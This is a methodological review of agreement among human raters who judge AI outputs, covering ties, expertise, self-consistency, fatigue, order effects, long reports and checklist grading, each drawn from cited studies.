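Most of these projects differ in several ways at once, so the most informative results are the few in which one thing changed and the rest stayed roughly constant.

Excluding ties raises agreement considerably. On *VisionArena* (2024), a comparison site for models that handle images, three experts judged the same 100 pairs. They agreed with each other 59% of the time with ties included and 77% with ties excluded. Agreement between site users and experts rose from 56% to 72%. Excluding ties leaves fewer categories and removes the pairs that people found hardest to separate. The computer scientists' 56.8%, with ties, is therefore about as good as many figures in the 70s without them. The early projects mostly reported the higher kind of figure. Stiennon and colleagues excluded indifferent answers, and Bai and colleagues kept a comparison in their datasets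 only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) uses a compromise rule that gives half a point when only one of the two raters calls a tie. Under this rule, it found 72% agreement on 119 examples. The same annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a single answer was acceptable, but more of that agreement may be due to chance because the question has only two possible answers.

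How close the two outputs are in quality matters about as much. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one that a person had written, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same fully trained model. Bai and colleagues saw a related decline in how often their reward model correctly predicted workers' choices, from 74% for answers from their earliest model to 67% for answers from their most heavily trained ones. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems redraw scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge scored each attempt. The judge and the human raters picked the same winner about half the time when the two scores were within two points of each other, and 87.0% of the time when the scores were more than ten points apart.

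Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowd workers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When raters instead gave a single overall preference on responses from the same round of the project, agreement fell to 61.7%. A likely reason is that an overall question leaves each rater to decide how much weight to give helpfulness and safety, so two people can agree that answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer but still disagree about which one to prefer.

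Studies differ on whether people agree more often on harm or on helpfulness. In *RMB* (2024), student annotators agreed 86% of the time on which answer was less harmful and 70% on which was more helpful. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators agreed slightly more often on helpfulness.

Factual questions don't guarantee agreement either. *SVGFaith* (2026) had people judge which of two computer drawings better fit a description. When two of them agreed, the third person's vote matched theirs 87.3% of the time, but this figure leaves out the most contentious pairs, on which the other two disagreed. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial research tool, medical experts judged whether an answer stated a particular claim. The average kappa between two experts was only 0.48. Alpha was 0.75 for questions about sepsis and 0.20 for immunology,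 although the immunology figure is based on just 16 claims.

Expertise helps mainly where there is something to check. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares an expert panel with a crowd panel on four qualities of summaries, using the correlation between one rater's scores and another's:

| Quality | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (do the facts match the article?) | 0.900 | 0.496 |
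| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.484 |
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.493 |
| Relevance (does it pick out what matters?) | 0.453 | 0.480 |

The experts' correlations were much higher than the crowd's on factual consistency and slightly lower on relevance, where they had to decide what was important. The crowd's correlations hardly vary between the four questions. Perhaps crowd workers formed a general impression of each summary and gave it similar marks on every question, though we can't tell from the correlations alone.

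Chiang and colleagues explain the Chatbot Arena results similarly. They attribute most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and most of the disagreement among experts to prompts that have no correct answer. But in the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons, one expert agreed with the visitors (83.1%) more often than with the other expert (79.4%).

### Mistakes or different preferences?

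Developers usually treat disagreement as random error, which a majority vote should reduce. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence for this. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common choice of three contractors instead of one contractor's choice.

A majority vote is less helpful if raters want different things, because it then shows only which preference is more common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that this is usually the case. They counted a pair as "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater had marked a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

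They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
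| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One model listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could disagree about which response is better, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

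The shares don't fully support that conclusion. The coders read pairs they already knew were disputed, and nearly any two chatbot answers differ in length or format. To show that length causes disputes, they would also have to count how often undisputed pairs differ in length. A rater who skims both answers and picks the longer one would produce the same pattern as a rater who wants more detail. The sorting also required judgement. When three of the authors coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62. The strong opposite preferences are better evidence, since undecided raters have little reason to call one answer much better.

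Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement by reviewing votes that users had cast on their site. Of the 133 votes that the reviewers felt able to assess, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% defensible but open to dispute, and 9% wrong. But only one reviewer assessed each vote, and seeing the user's choice may have led reviewers to find reasons for it.

Kraus and Kroll take a middle position and say that what disagreement means depends on the task. If people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, someone has made a mistake. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and the spread of answers is part of the result. Even then, some of the spread is noise, because people working on subjective tasks also get tired and misread instructions.

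The largest study of how much preferences differ, Meta's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between answers selected to express different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. Within every country, people's average choices varied widely, both between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression.

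Some of this spread must be chance. Each choice was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and if the prompts were evenly divided, each person saw only about seven on each of these dimensions. If people clicked at random, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Checking whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread is real.

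The same study gives a reason to distrust high agreement in ordinary datasets. Raters with opposite values can't disagree about religion if neither answer mentions it. Developers usually produce the candidate answers by sampling from a model several times, and the 21 models in the study mostly expressed secular and self-expressive values. On average, a set of four sampled answers included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time.

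Hiring and filtering can raise agreement too. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements when hiring. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so agreement calculated from it will be too high. But filtering can't fully explain the agreement, because Ouyang and colleagues' second group had taken no screening test and its members agreed with each other more often than the screened contractors did. The two groups may have judged different answers, which would weaken the comparison.

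More data of the same kind won't settle whether raters disagree because of errors or stable differences in taste, since both can produce the same agreement figures. Stable rankings don't settle it either. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ranking of AI systems from random halves of their raters, it hardly changed (the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.98), although individual raters agreed only 56.8% of the time. Random errors would average out, but so would the preferences of two camps with opposite tastes, as long as both halves contained the camps in similar proportions.

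*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. Ouyang and colleagues came close to testing for systematic variation when they split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences, but individual differences could have cancelled out within each group. A finer test is possible when many people judge the same answers. If the same people keep taking the same side, their disagreement is not random. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have released a dataset of this kind, with over 2,500 sets of answers that were each judged by at least ten people.

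In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so many of their initial differences were probably oversights or different readings of the task. Some of the agreement may also have been politeness, since people can give way in a discussion without changing their minds.

The most direct way to test why raters disagree is to show them the same pair again. If slips of attention caused all the disagreement, raters would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts repeated 94% of their own choices after at least two weeks but matched another expert on only 82%. This suggests some lasting differences between people, unless the experts remembered their earlier votes.

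## Do raters agree with themselves, and does this change over a long session?

Two raters can disagree because their tastes differ, but that can't explain why one rater picks answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday. Her attention or her reading of the instructions may have changed, or she may never have had a firm opinion.

A simple model shows how much error a given rate of self-agreement implies. Suppose a rater records her real preference with probability $p$ and the opposite one otherwise, independently each time. She then makes the same choice twice with probability

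$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed with themselves 94% of the time, which corresponds to a $p$ of 0.97, or about three slips in a hundred judgements. Two raters with identical tastes and the same slip rate would also agree with each other 94% of the time, but the experts agreed with each other only 82% of the time. At 68% self-agreement, $p$ is 0.80, so one judgement in five goes against the rater's own preference.

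### Showing people the same item twice

In a test-retest study, a rater judges an item, does something else for a while, and then judges the same item again, ideally without knowing it is a repeat. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which inflates measured self-agreement. Raters who have come to understand the task better may change an answer for good reason, which lowers it. A longer gap between the two judgments weakens memory but leaves more time for learning, so no length of gap avoids both problems.

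Everyday preferences seem much less stable than the experts' judgements of scientific answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored personal details. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Some of the other 32% were probably changes to "about the same" rather than reversals, so the slip rate may be lower than one in five.

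Participants made the same choice again 73.9% of the time when they had first marked it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had marked it "slightly better". The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their main tests. Weak preferences are probably less stable than strong ones, but this study had only 29 weak preferences, and the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points.

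Repeats can also be hidden in ordinary labelling work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled examples and noted which ones they found annoying. Of the 80 hidden repeats each annotator saw, one gave the same label to 61 (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). Kreutzer and colleagues used repeats to test whether people are more consistent when they rate translations or when they choose between them.

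### One greeting, three scores

Survey researchers have long worried that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, the correlation between their answers was close to zero for many respondents and issues. He called such answers non-attitudes. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback on AI also contains non-attitudes, along with opinions people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

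They looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The gaps ran from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues then judged what lay behind each case:

| Their interpretation | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
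|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Opinion built on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a moral judgement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

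These percentages are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings, because the search kept only pairs with scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show how common non-attitudes are. They also report that 19.9% of similar pairs scored by the same person were at least 15 points apart (136 pairs). That isn't a rate of self-contradiction, because the replies were different in 71 of those 136 pairs, and a person may reasonably like one more than the other.

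The labels in the table are debatable as well. Someone who gives a greeting 50 and later 100 may have a clear opinion of it but no fixed idea of what score a flawless, trivial reply deserves. The greeting may also have appeared in two different conversations and suited one better than the other.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

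The rate ranged from 5.0% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24.2% for the reactor pair. A pair about finding security flaws in an app had a rate of 22.2%, and it is better evidence of unstable judgement than the reactor pair. Its two versions had nearly the same average rating, 48.2 and 49.3, so individual ratings must have shifted in both directions. The reactor versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that many raters saw a real difference between the requests.

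Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they count reversals on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts for panels of the more consistent raters and on 11 for panels of the less consistent ones. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts (28 of 150). If so, keeping only the consistent raters reversed about 11% of the verdicts.

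"Consistent" also has a different meaning in this analysis. For each rater, the analysis divides the variance of the ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance in random sets of that rater's ratings. A rater who separates mild from serious prompts within a theme can therefore count as inconsistent. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half removes many of the lenient raters, which alone would change some verdicts.

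Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these raters contradicted themselves because they weren't paying attention. First, PluriHarms excluded anyone who failed its attention checks, and the remaining raters handled clear cases sensibly but still gave very different scores to reworded prompts. Second, the type of contradiction in PRISM depended on the content, with all 18 contradictions about greetings and other small talk classed as "no real opinion". That pattern is partly built in, because the coders used the type of content to decide what counted as having no opinion. The PluriHarms evidence is stronger but not decisive, because a rater who skims will still see that a question about bankers' degrees is harmless, but may miss the words "ignoring alarms" in a technical request.

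### Hundreds of judgements in a row

A slip is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but a long session can also make a rater's scores drift steadily up or down. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this type of feedback. Most of the measurements come from marking, translation and data labelling.

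The largest dataset concerns university coursework. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that teachers gave lower marks to work they graded later, wrote more negative and less polite comments on it, and graded it less well. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* reports a difference of 3 to 4 points out of 100 between early and late work. Weaker students may submit late and so be graded last, which would exaggerate the effect. But the grading software lists students alphabetically by default, and FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports a gap of 0.6 points between surnames early and late in the alphabet, which late submission is unlikely to explain.

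*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of spoken English under four schedules that differed in hours worked per day and time between breaks. Raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate and more consistent.

The evidence for fatigue in data labelling is weaker than it first appears. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 Setswana tweets in seven batches. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that assumes all categories are equally common, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

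However, tweets in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels would produce runs of about 1.6 anyway, so a slightly more lopsided mix in the later batches could explain much of the growth. The changes in speed don't fit a simple fatigue explanation either, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

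The timing of the labels predicted agreement much better. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the growing gaps between labels to coursework deadlines. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have been sitting in the same room and talking, which could explain some of the early agreement.

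Other studies find little overall decline. *Cascading Biases* (2022) measured shortcuts, such as working unusually fast or copying from the passage, among crowd workers writing reading-comprehension questions. The correlations between these shortcuts and the number of questions a worker had already written ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. Translation raters in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) got faster, but mostly over the first 15% of their work, which looks more like learning than tiredness.

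Averages like these can hide people who change in opposite directions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One worker improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. That worker passed eight of the ten attention checks, enough to count as diligent. The researchers picked three workers because their accuracy changed, so the examples show only that such drift happens. Still, passing attention checks doesn't guarantee steady accuracy, which weakens Ghafouri and colleagues' reply about inattention.

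### The influence of the previous item

Even a fresh and careful rater may score an item differently depending on what came just before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested this with a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{previous score} + \beta_2 \times \text{reference score} + \text{error}$$

The reference score stands for the item's true quality. Experts supplied it for some tasks, and for translations it was the average of at least 15 workers. If people judged each item by itself, $\beta_1$ would be zero. For translations rated on a 100-point slider, it was positive, meaning that a good translation pulled up the score of the next one. Each batch had 100 sentences, and the effect faded over the batch except among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks:

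| Part of the batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Mathur and colleagues suggest that competent workers need time to get used to the scale. If so, this type of error is worse at the beginning of a session than at the end.

Translations that followed a high-scoring sentence received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. For a rater with Ana's spread of scores, that is about 4 points out of 100. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since some good sentences will happen to follow other good ones in a fixed order. The regression implies a gap of only about 0.07 for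 good workers, but this is probably too low, because its reference average contains the same bias.

The effect reversed when workers had two options. When deciding which of two events happened first, they tended to switch answers. Among good workers, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 36% in the probability of an answer they had just given. Workers may have expected the two answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black, or they may have contrasted each item with the one before.

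Contrast can occur on longer scales too. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed less subjective and got a lower score. This is one person's impression, but it is the opposite of the pattern in the translation ratings, so the direction of carry-over is hard to predict for a new task.

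The same mechanism can act over weeks when the outputs are improving. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), people placed items one at a time into one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth to the highest. They overestimated the first large item, presumably because it stood out against the small ones they had seen before it. Raters see a similar sequence during AI training because, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out, the model they are judging is still learning. Raters who started with clumsy answers may score the first competent one too high, then give the same answer a lower score once competent answers are common. If their average score stays at 4 out of 5 for three months, the model may have stopped improving, or their standards may have risen as fast as its answers improved.

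### Detecting drift

Repeated items can be used to separate drift from random error. If a rater scores the same answers early and late in a session, the average change in her scores estimates her drift, because the answers are the same both times. The scatter of the changes around that average reflects random error. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the error in a single score, because each change includes the error from two scores.

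Small drifts take many repeats to detect. If the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point slider, 20 repeats measure the average change to within about 6 points either way. Detecting a change of 3 to 4 points, the size found in university marking, would take about 60 repeats.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5% to 8% of each person's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, a person whose true self-agreement is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%. Repeats also can't detect a consistent misreading, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still agree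 with themselves.

A calibration set is a group of items that several raters all score, so that differences between their scores can't come from differences in the material. WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, collected such sets in 2022. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) used them to show that raters differ greatly in how they use a 0-to-100 scale, even when they judge the same translations. A set scored only at the start of a session shows which raters are severe and which are lenient, but not whether their scoring drifts. To detect drift, raters have to score some of the same items again later in the session.

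Quality checks can affect the ratings. WMT's raters judged isolated sentences until 2018, but from 2019 they could judge sentences within a document. To check the raters, the organisers included some translations they had deliberately damaged. Knowles and Lo found that raters gave repeated sentences slightly lower scores after seeing damaged sentences earlier in the same document. A researcher who looked only at the repeats could mistake this for raters becoming stricter over time.

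Standardising each rater's scores doesn't remove drift within a session, because it subtracts the same average from the first score and the last. Standardising each batch separately would remove drift between batches, but it would also remove any real difference in quality between them.

The usual protection against drift is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. Suppose every rater grows steadily harsher, and by the end of a session would score the same item 6 points lower than at the start. If all raters see the items in the same order, the last item scores 3 points lower than it would have mid-session, no matter how many people rate it. With separate random orders, the shift for any one item varies from rater to rater, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Averaging 15 raters reduces that standard deviation to about 0.4.

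Drift still affects every individual score, and many training datasets have only one or a few judgements per item. Mathur and colleagues similarly find that in translation, averages for whole systems should be safe when the order of systems is random, but scores for single sentences are not. Researchers use these single-sentence scores to train automatic metrics.

One of the annotators of antitheses found 5.6% of the examples from one group of recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. Because the order was random, this drift affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were still reasonably fair, but the overall percentage of annoying examples was not trustworthy.

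Shuffling works only for items that exist at the same time. A developer who collects ratings in January and again in June can't tell from those ratings alone whether the model changed or the raters' standards did. Mixing some of January's answers into June's batch to be rated again would show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

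## What changes when the output being judged is long?

Most of the judgements described so far are of answers that take a minute or two to read. AI systems now also write research reports, prepare slide decks and work for hours on a single task. A long output gives raters more evidence to judge it by, but they can take in only a smaller share of it.

### Why raters diverge on long outputs

Raters of a long output often examine different parts of it. Suppose a research report makes 40 factual claims, two of them false, and each rater has time to check eight claims picked at random. Each rater has a 36% chance of finding a false claim, so two raters will agree on whether the report contains errors about 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²), even if neither misjudges any claim they check. If they decided by coin toss, they would agree 50% of the time. If the report made only eight claims, both raters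 would check all of them and always agree.

Raters can also find the same error but weigh it differently. If a legal memo has nine sound sections and a tenth that cites an invented court case, a rater who averages over the sections might give it 9 out of 10, while one who considers what would happen if a lawyer filed it might give it 2. Raters may also forget what they read earlier, so a rater on page 30 may miss that it contradicts page 3.

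When checking takes too long, raters may instead judge an output by surface features such as length. Length and detail were the most common apparent cause of disputes over chatbot answers, and participants in *Plausibility as Failure* trusted dense answers with many references. Raters who share this habit will still agree with one another, even when their ratings are wrong.

### Judging a summary clause by clause

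The clearest evidence comes from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which compared two ways of judging the same outputs. It first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, 73% of which had no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 44 papers that included one, 37 asked raters to judge the whole summary at once, and only 12 reported how much the raters agreed.

They then collected judgements of 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. The question was faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary says. In one method, three raters scored each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the papers. In the other, three raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table gives the standard deviation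 between raters, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

A smaller standard deviation doesn't always mean better measurement. If every summary scored between 85 and 95, raters' scores would be close even if the raters couldn't tell good summaries from bad ones. But the clause scores also gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics correlate with human judgement, and that correlation doesn't depend on the spread of the scores. For the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

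Some of the improvement may come from asking a clearer question. The share of clauses that the source supports has a definite value, whereas each rater has to decide what a faithfulness score of 70 out of 100 means. For the stories, the whole-summary scores also came from an earlier project with different raters.

### The arithmetic of splitting

Splitting reduces noise in the same way as averaging several raters. Suppose a rater judges $m$ parts separately, and the error in each judgement has variance $v$. If the errors are independent, their mean has variance $v/m$. If any two of them have correlation $c$, it is

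$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

With ten parts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is $0.37v$, compared with $0.1v$ for independent errors. However many parts there are, the variance can't fall below $0.3v$. Going from ten parts to a hundred would multiply the rater's work by ten but reduce the variance only from $0.37v$ to $0.307v$.

A rater's errors on different parts of a long output are correlated when the rater is strict throughout, misreads the instructions, or likes the opening and so judges the rest more leniently.

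The formula also shows how averaging very coarse judgements can produce a precise score. When Krishna and colleagues planted errors in some summaries, raters judged 93% of clauses correctly. If each clause is scored 0 or 100, a 7% error rate gives a single judgement a standard deviation of about 26 points, larger than that of any whole-summary score in the table. Averaging over 20 clauses, roughly the number in a 200-word summary, reduces this to 5.7 points if the errors are independent, or 14.8 if their correlation is 0.3. The measured values of 6.8 to 9.3 therefore suggest that raters' errors on different clauses were only weakly correlated, assuming they made mistakes about as often on real summaries as on those with planted errors.

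### What splitting loses

Judging an output clause by clause takes time. In the test with planted errors, the median judgement took 41 seconds, so 20 clauses would take about 14 minutes. Highlighting the source sentences that seemed to match a clause didn't make raters more accurate, and nearly all the raters who were asked said they had to read the whole source anyway.

Judging a random half of the clauses saves some of this time. It ranked the summaries in a similar order to judging every clause, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. When raters judged 30% or less of the clauses in the biomedical summaries, their scores varied more than whole-summary ratings did.

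A plain average also counts every clause equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong publication year. Clause-by-clause ratings can miss problems with the summary as a whole, which may repeat itself, jump about or leave out the main finding even if every sentence is true. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness and warn that their results may not extend to coherence or to the choice of what to include. In the earlier comparison of four summary qualities, experts agreed far more on factual consistency than on coherence or relevance, so the best evidence for clause-by-clause judging is for a quality on which experts already agreed relatively well.

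These summaries also averaged only a little over 200 words, and even the longest dataset in the survey averaged 547, so the results provide little evidence about judging a book.

### Experts grading reports and professional work

More recent projects have asked experts to judge much longer outputs, usually as a whole. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues had five specialists rank research reports that three AI systems had written in answer to the same question. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues discarded weak reports so that the pairs were close in quality, then had 16 experts choose between the two reports in a pair. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), twelve annotators compared reports that combine text and images.

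Two other projects cover paid work more broadly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) took tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average, and asked experts in each occupation whether they preferred the AI's work or a human's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 mostly freelance projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of the human's, and separately compared the work of two agents.

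| Source | Judgement | Time per judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three reports, ties allowed | 45–50 minutes | 55.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Choose between two reports | Not given | 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | Choose between two reports | Not given | 69.8%, calculation unknown |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | AI's work against a human's, ties allowed | Over an hour | 70.8%, half a point if only one grader calls a tie |
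| Mazeika and colleagues | Accept or reject | 11.4 minutes | 94.4% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Compare two agents, ties allowed | 17.4 minutes | 56.9% |

Apart from the 94.4%, these figures are close to those for short answers. The GDPval figure can be compared directly with the 72% agreement that *How Far Can Camels Go?* found on chatbot answers, because both used the same half-point rule. Length may still make outputs harder to rate reliably. GDPval's graders were experts who spent over an hour on each comparison, and that care may have made up for the difficulty of the material.

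The 70.8% agreement should be compared with the 50% or more expected by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement for weaker models and explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a human's. Lopsided results also raise chance agreement, to about 75% if graders preferred the human's work 85% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the standard agreement coefficients less suitable for their ordinal scores, but ordinal alpha would have suited them.

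The same problem is more serious for the 94.4% agreement rate, because the agents tested in 2025 passed only 0.8% to 2.5% of the projects. If each evaluator accepted 4% of the work, slightly more than was accepted by majority vote, evaluators would agree 92% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.27.

Many failures were also obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. This helps explain how evaluators could judge a 29-hour project in 11 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a pass rate of 41.3%. At that rate, chance agreement is only 52%, and an agreement figure from 2025 is a poor guide to how reliably people judge the newer work.

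When evaluators compared agents, they picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most of their disagreements were between a winner and a tie. If both percentages refer to pairs of evaluators, the GDPval rule would raise the agreement rate from 56.9% to about 75%.

For research reports, Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall rankings are good enough for comparing systems but not for judging particular qualities of a single report. To judge those qualities, they had experts flag irrelevant paragraphs, rate how well the report covered the topic, and check whether citations supported five to eight central claims. Because each expert chose which claims to check, two experts could examine different evidence.

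### Checklists

A checklist splits the judgement by question instead of by passage. Raters answer yes or no to a series of criteria, such as "The answer tells the user to call an ambulance", and each criterion carries points. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Each judgement is as coarse as possible, but ten equally weighted criteria produce 11 different totals, and ten with different weights can produce up to 1,024. The result is a fine scale on which no rater ever has to choose between a 71 and a 76.

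People can agree very well when the criteria are precise. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians break down the ideal answer to each medical case into small criteria. Three other physicians then made 1,296 yes/no judgements of one model's answers about laboratory reports. Each of the three was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements between those two, and the average kappa was 0.810.

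Agreement was much lower on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. Since 77% of the judgements were "yes", chance agreement is about 65%, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36.

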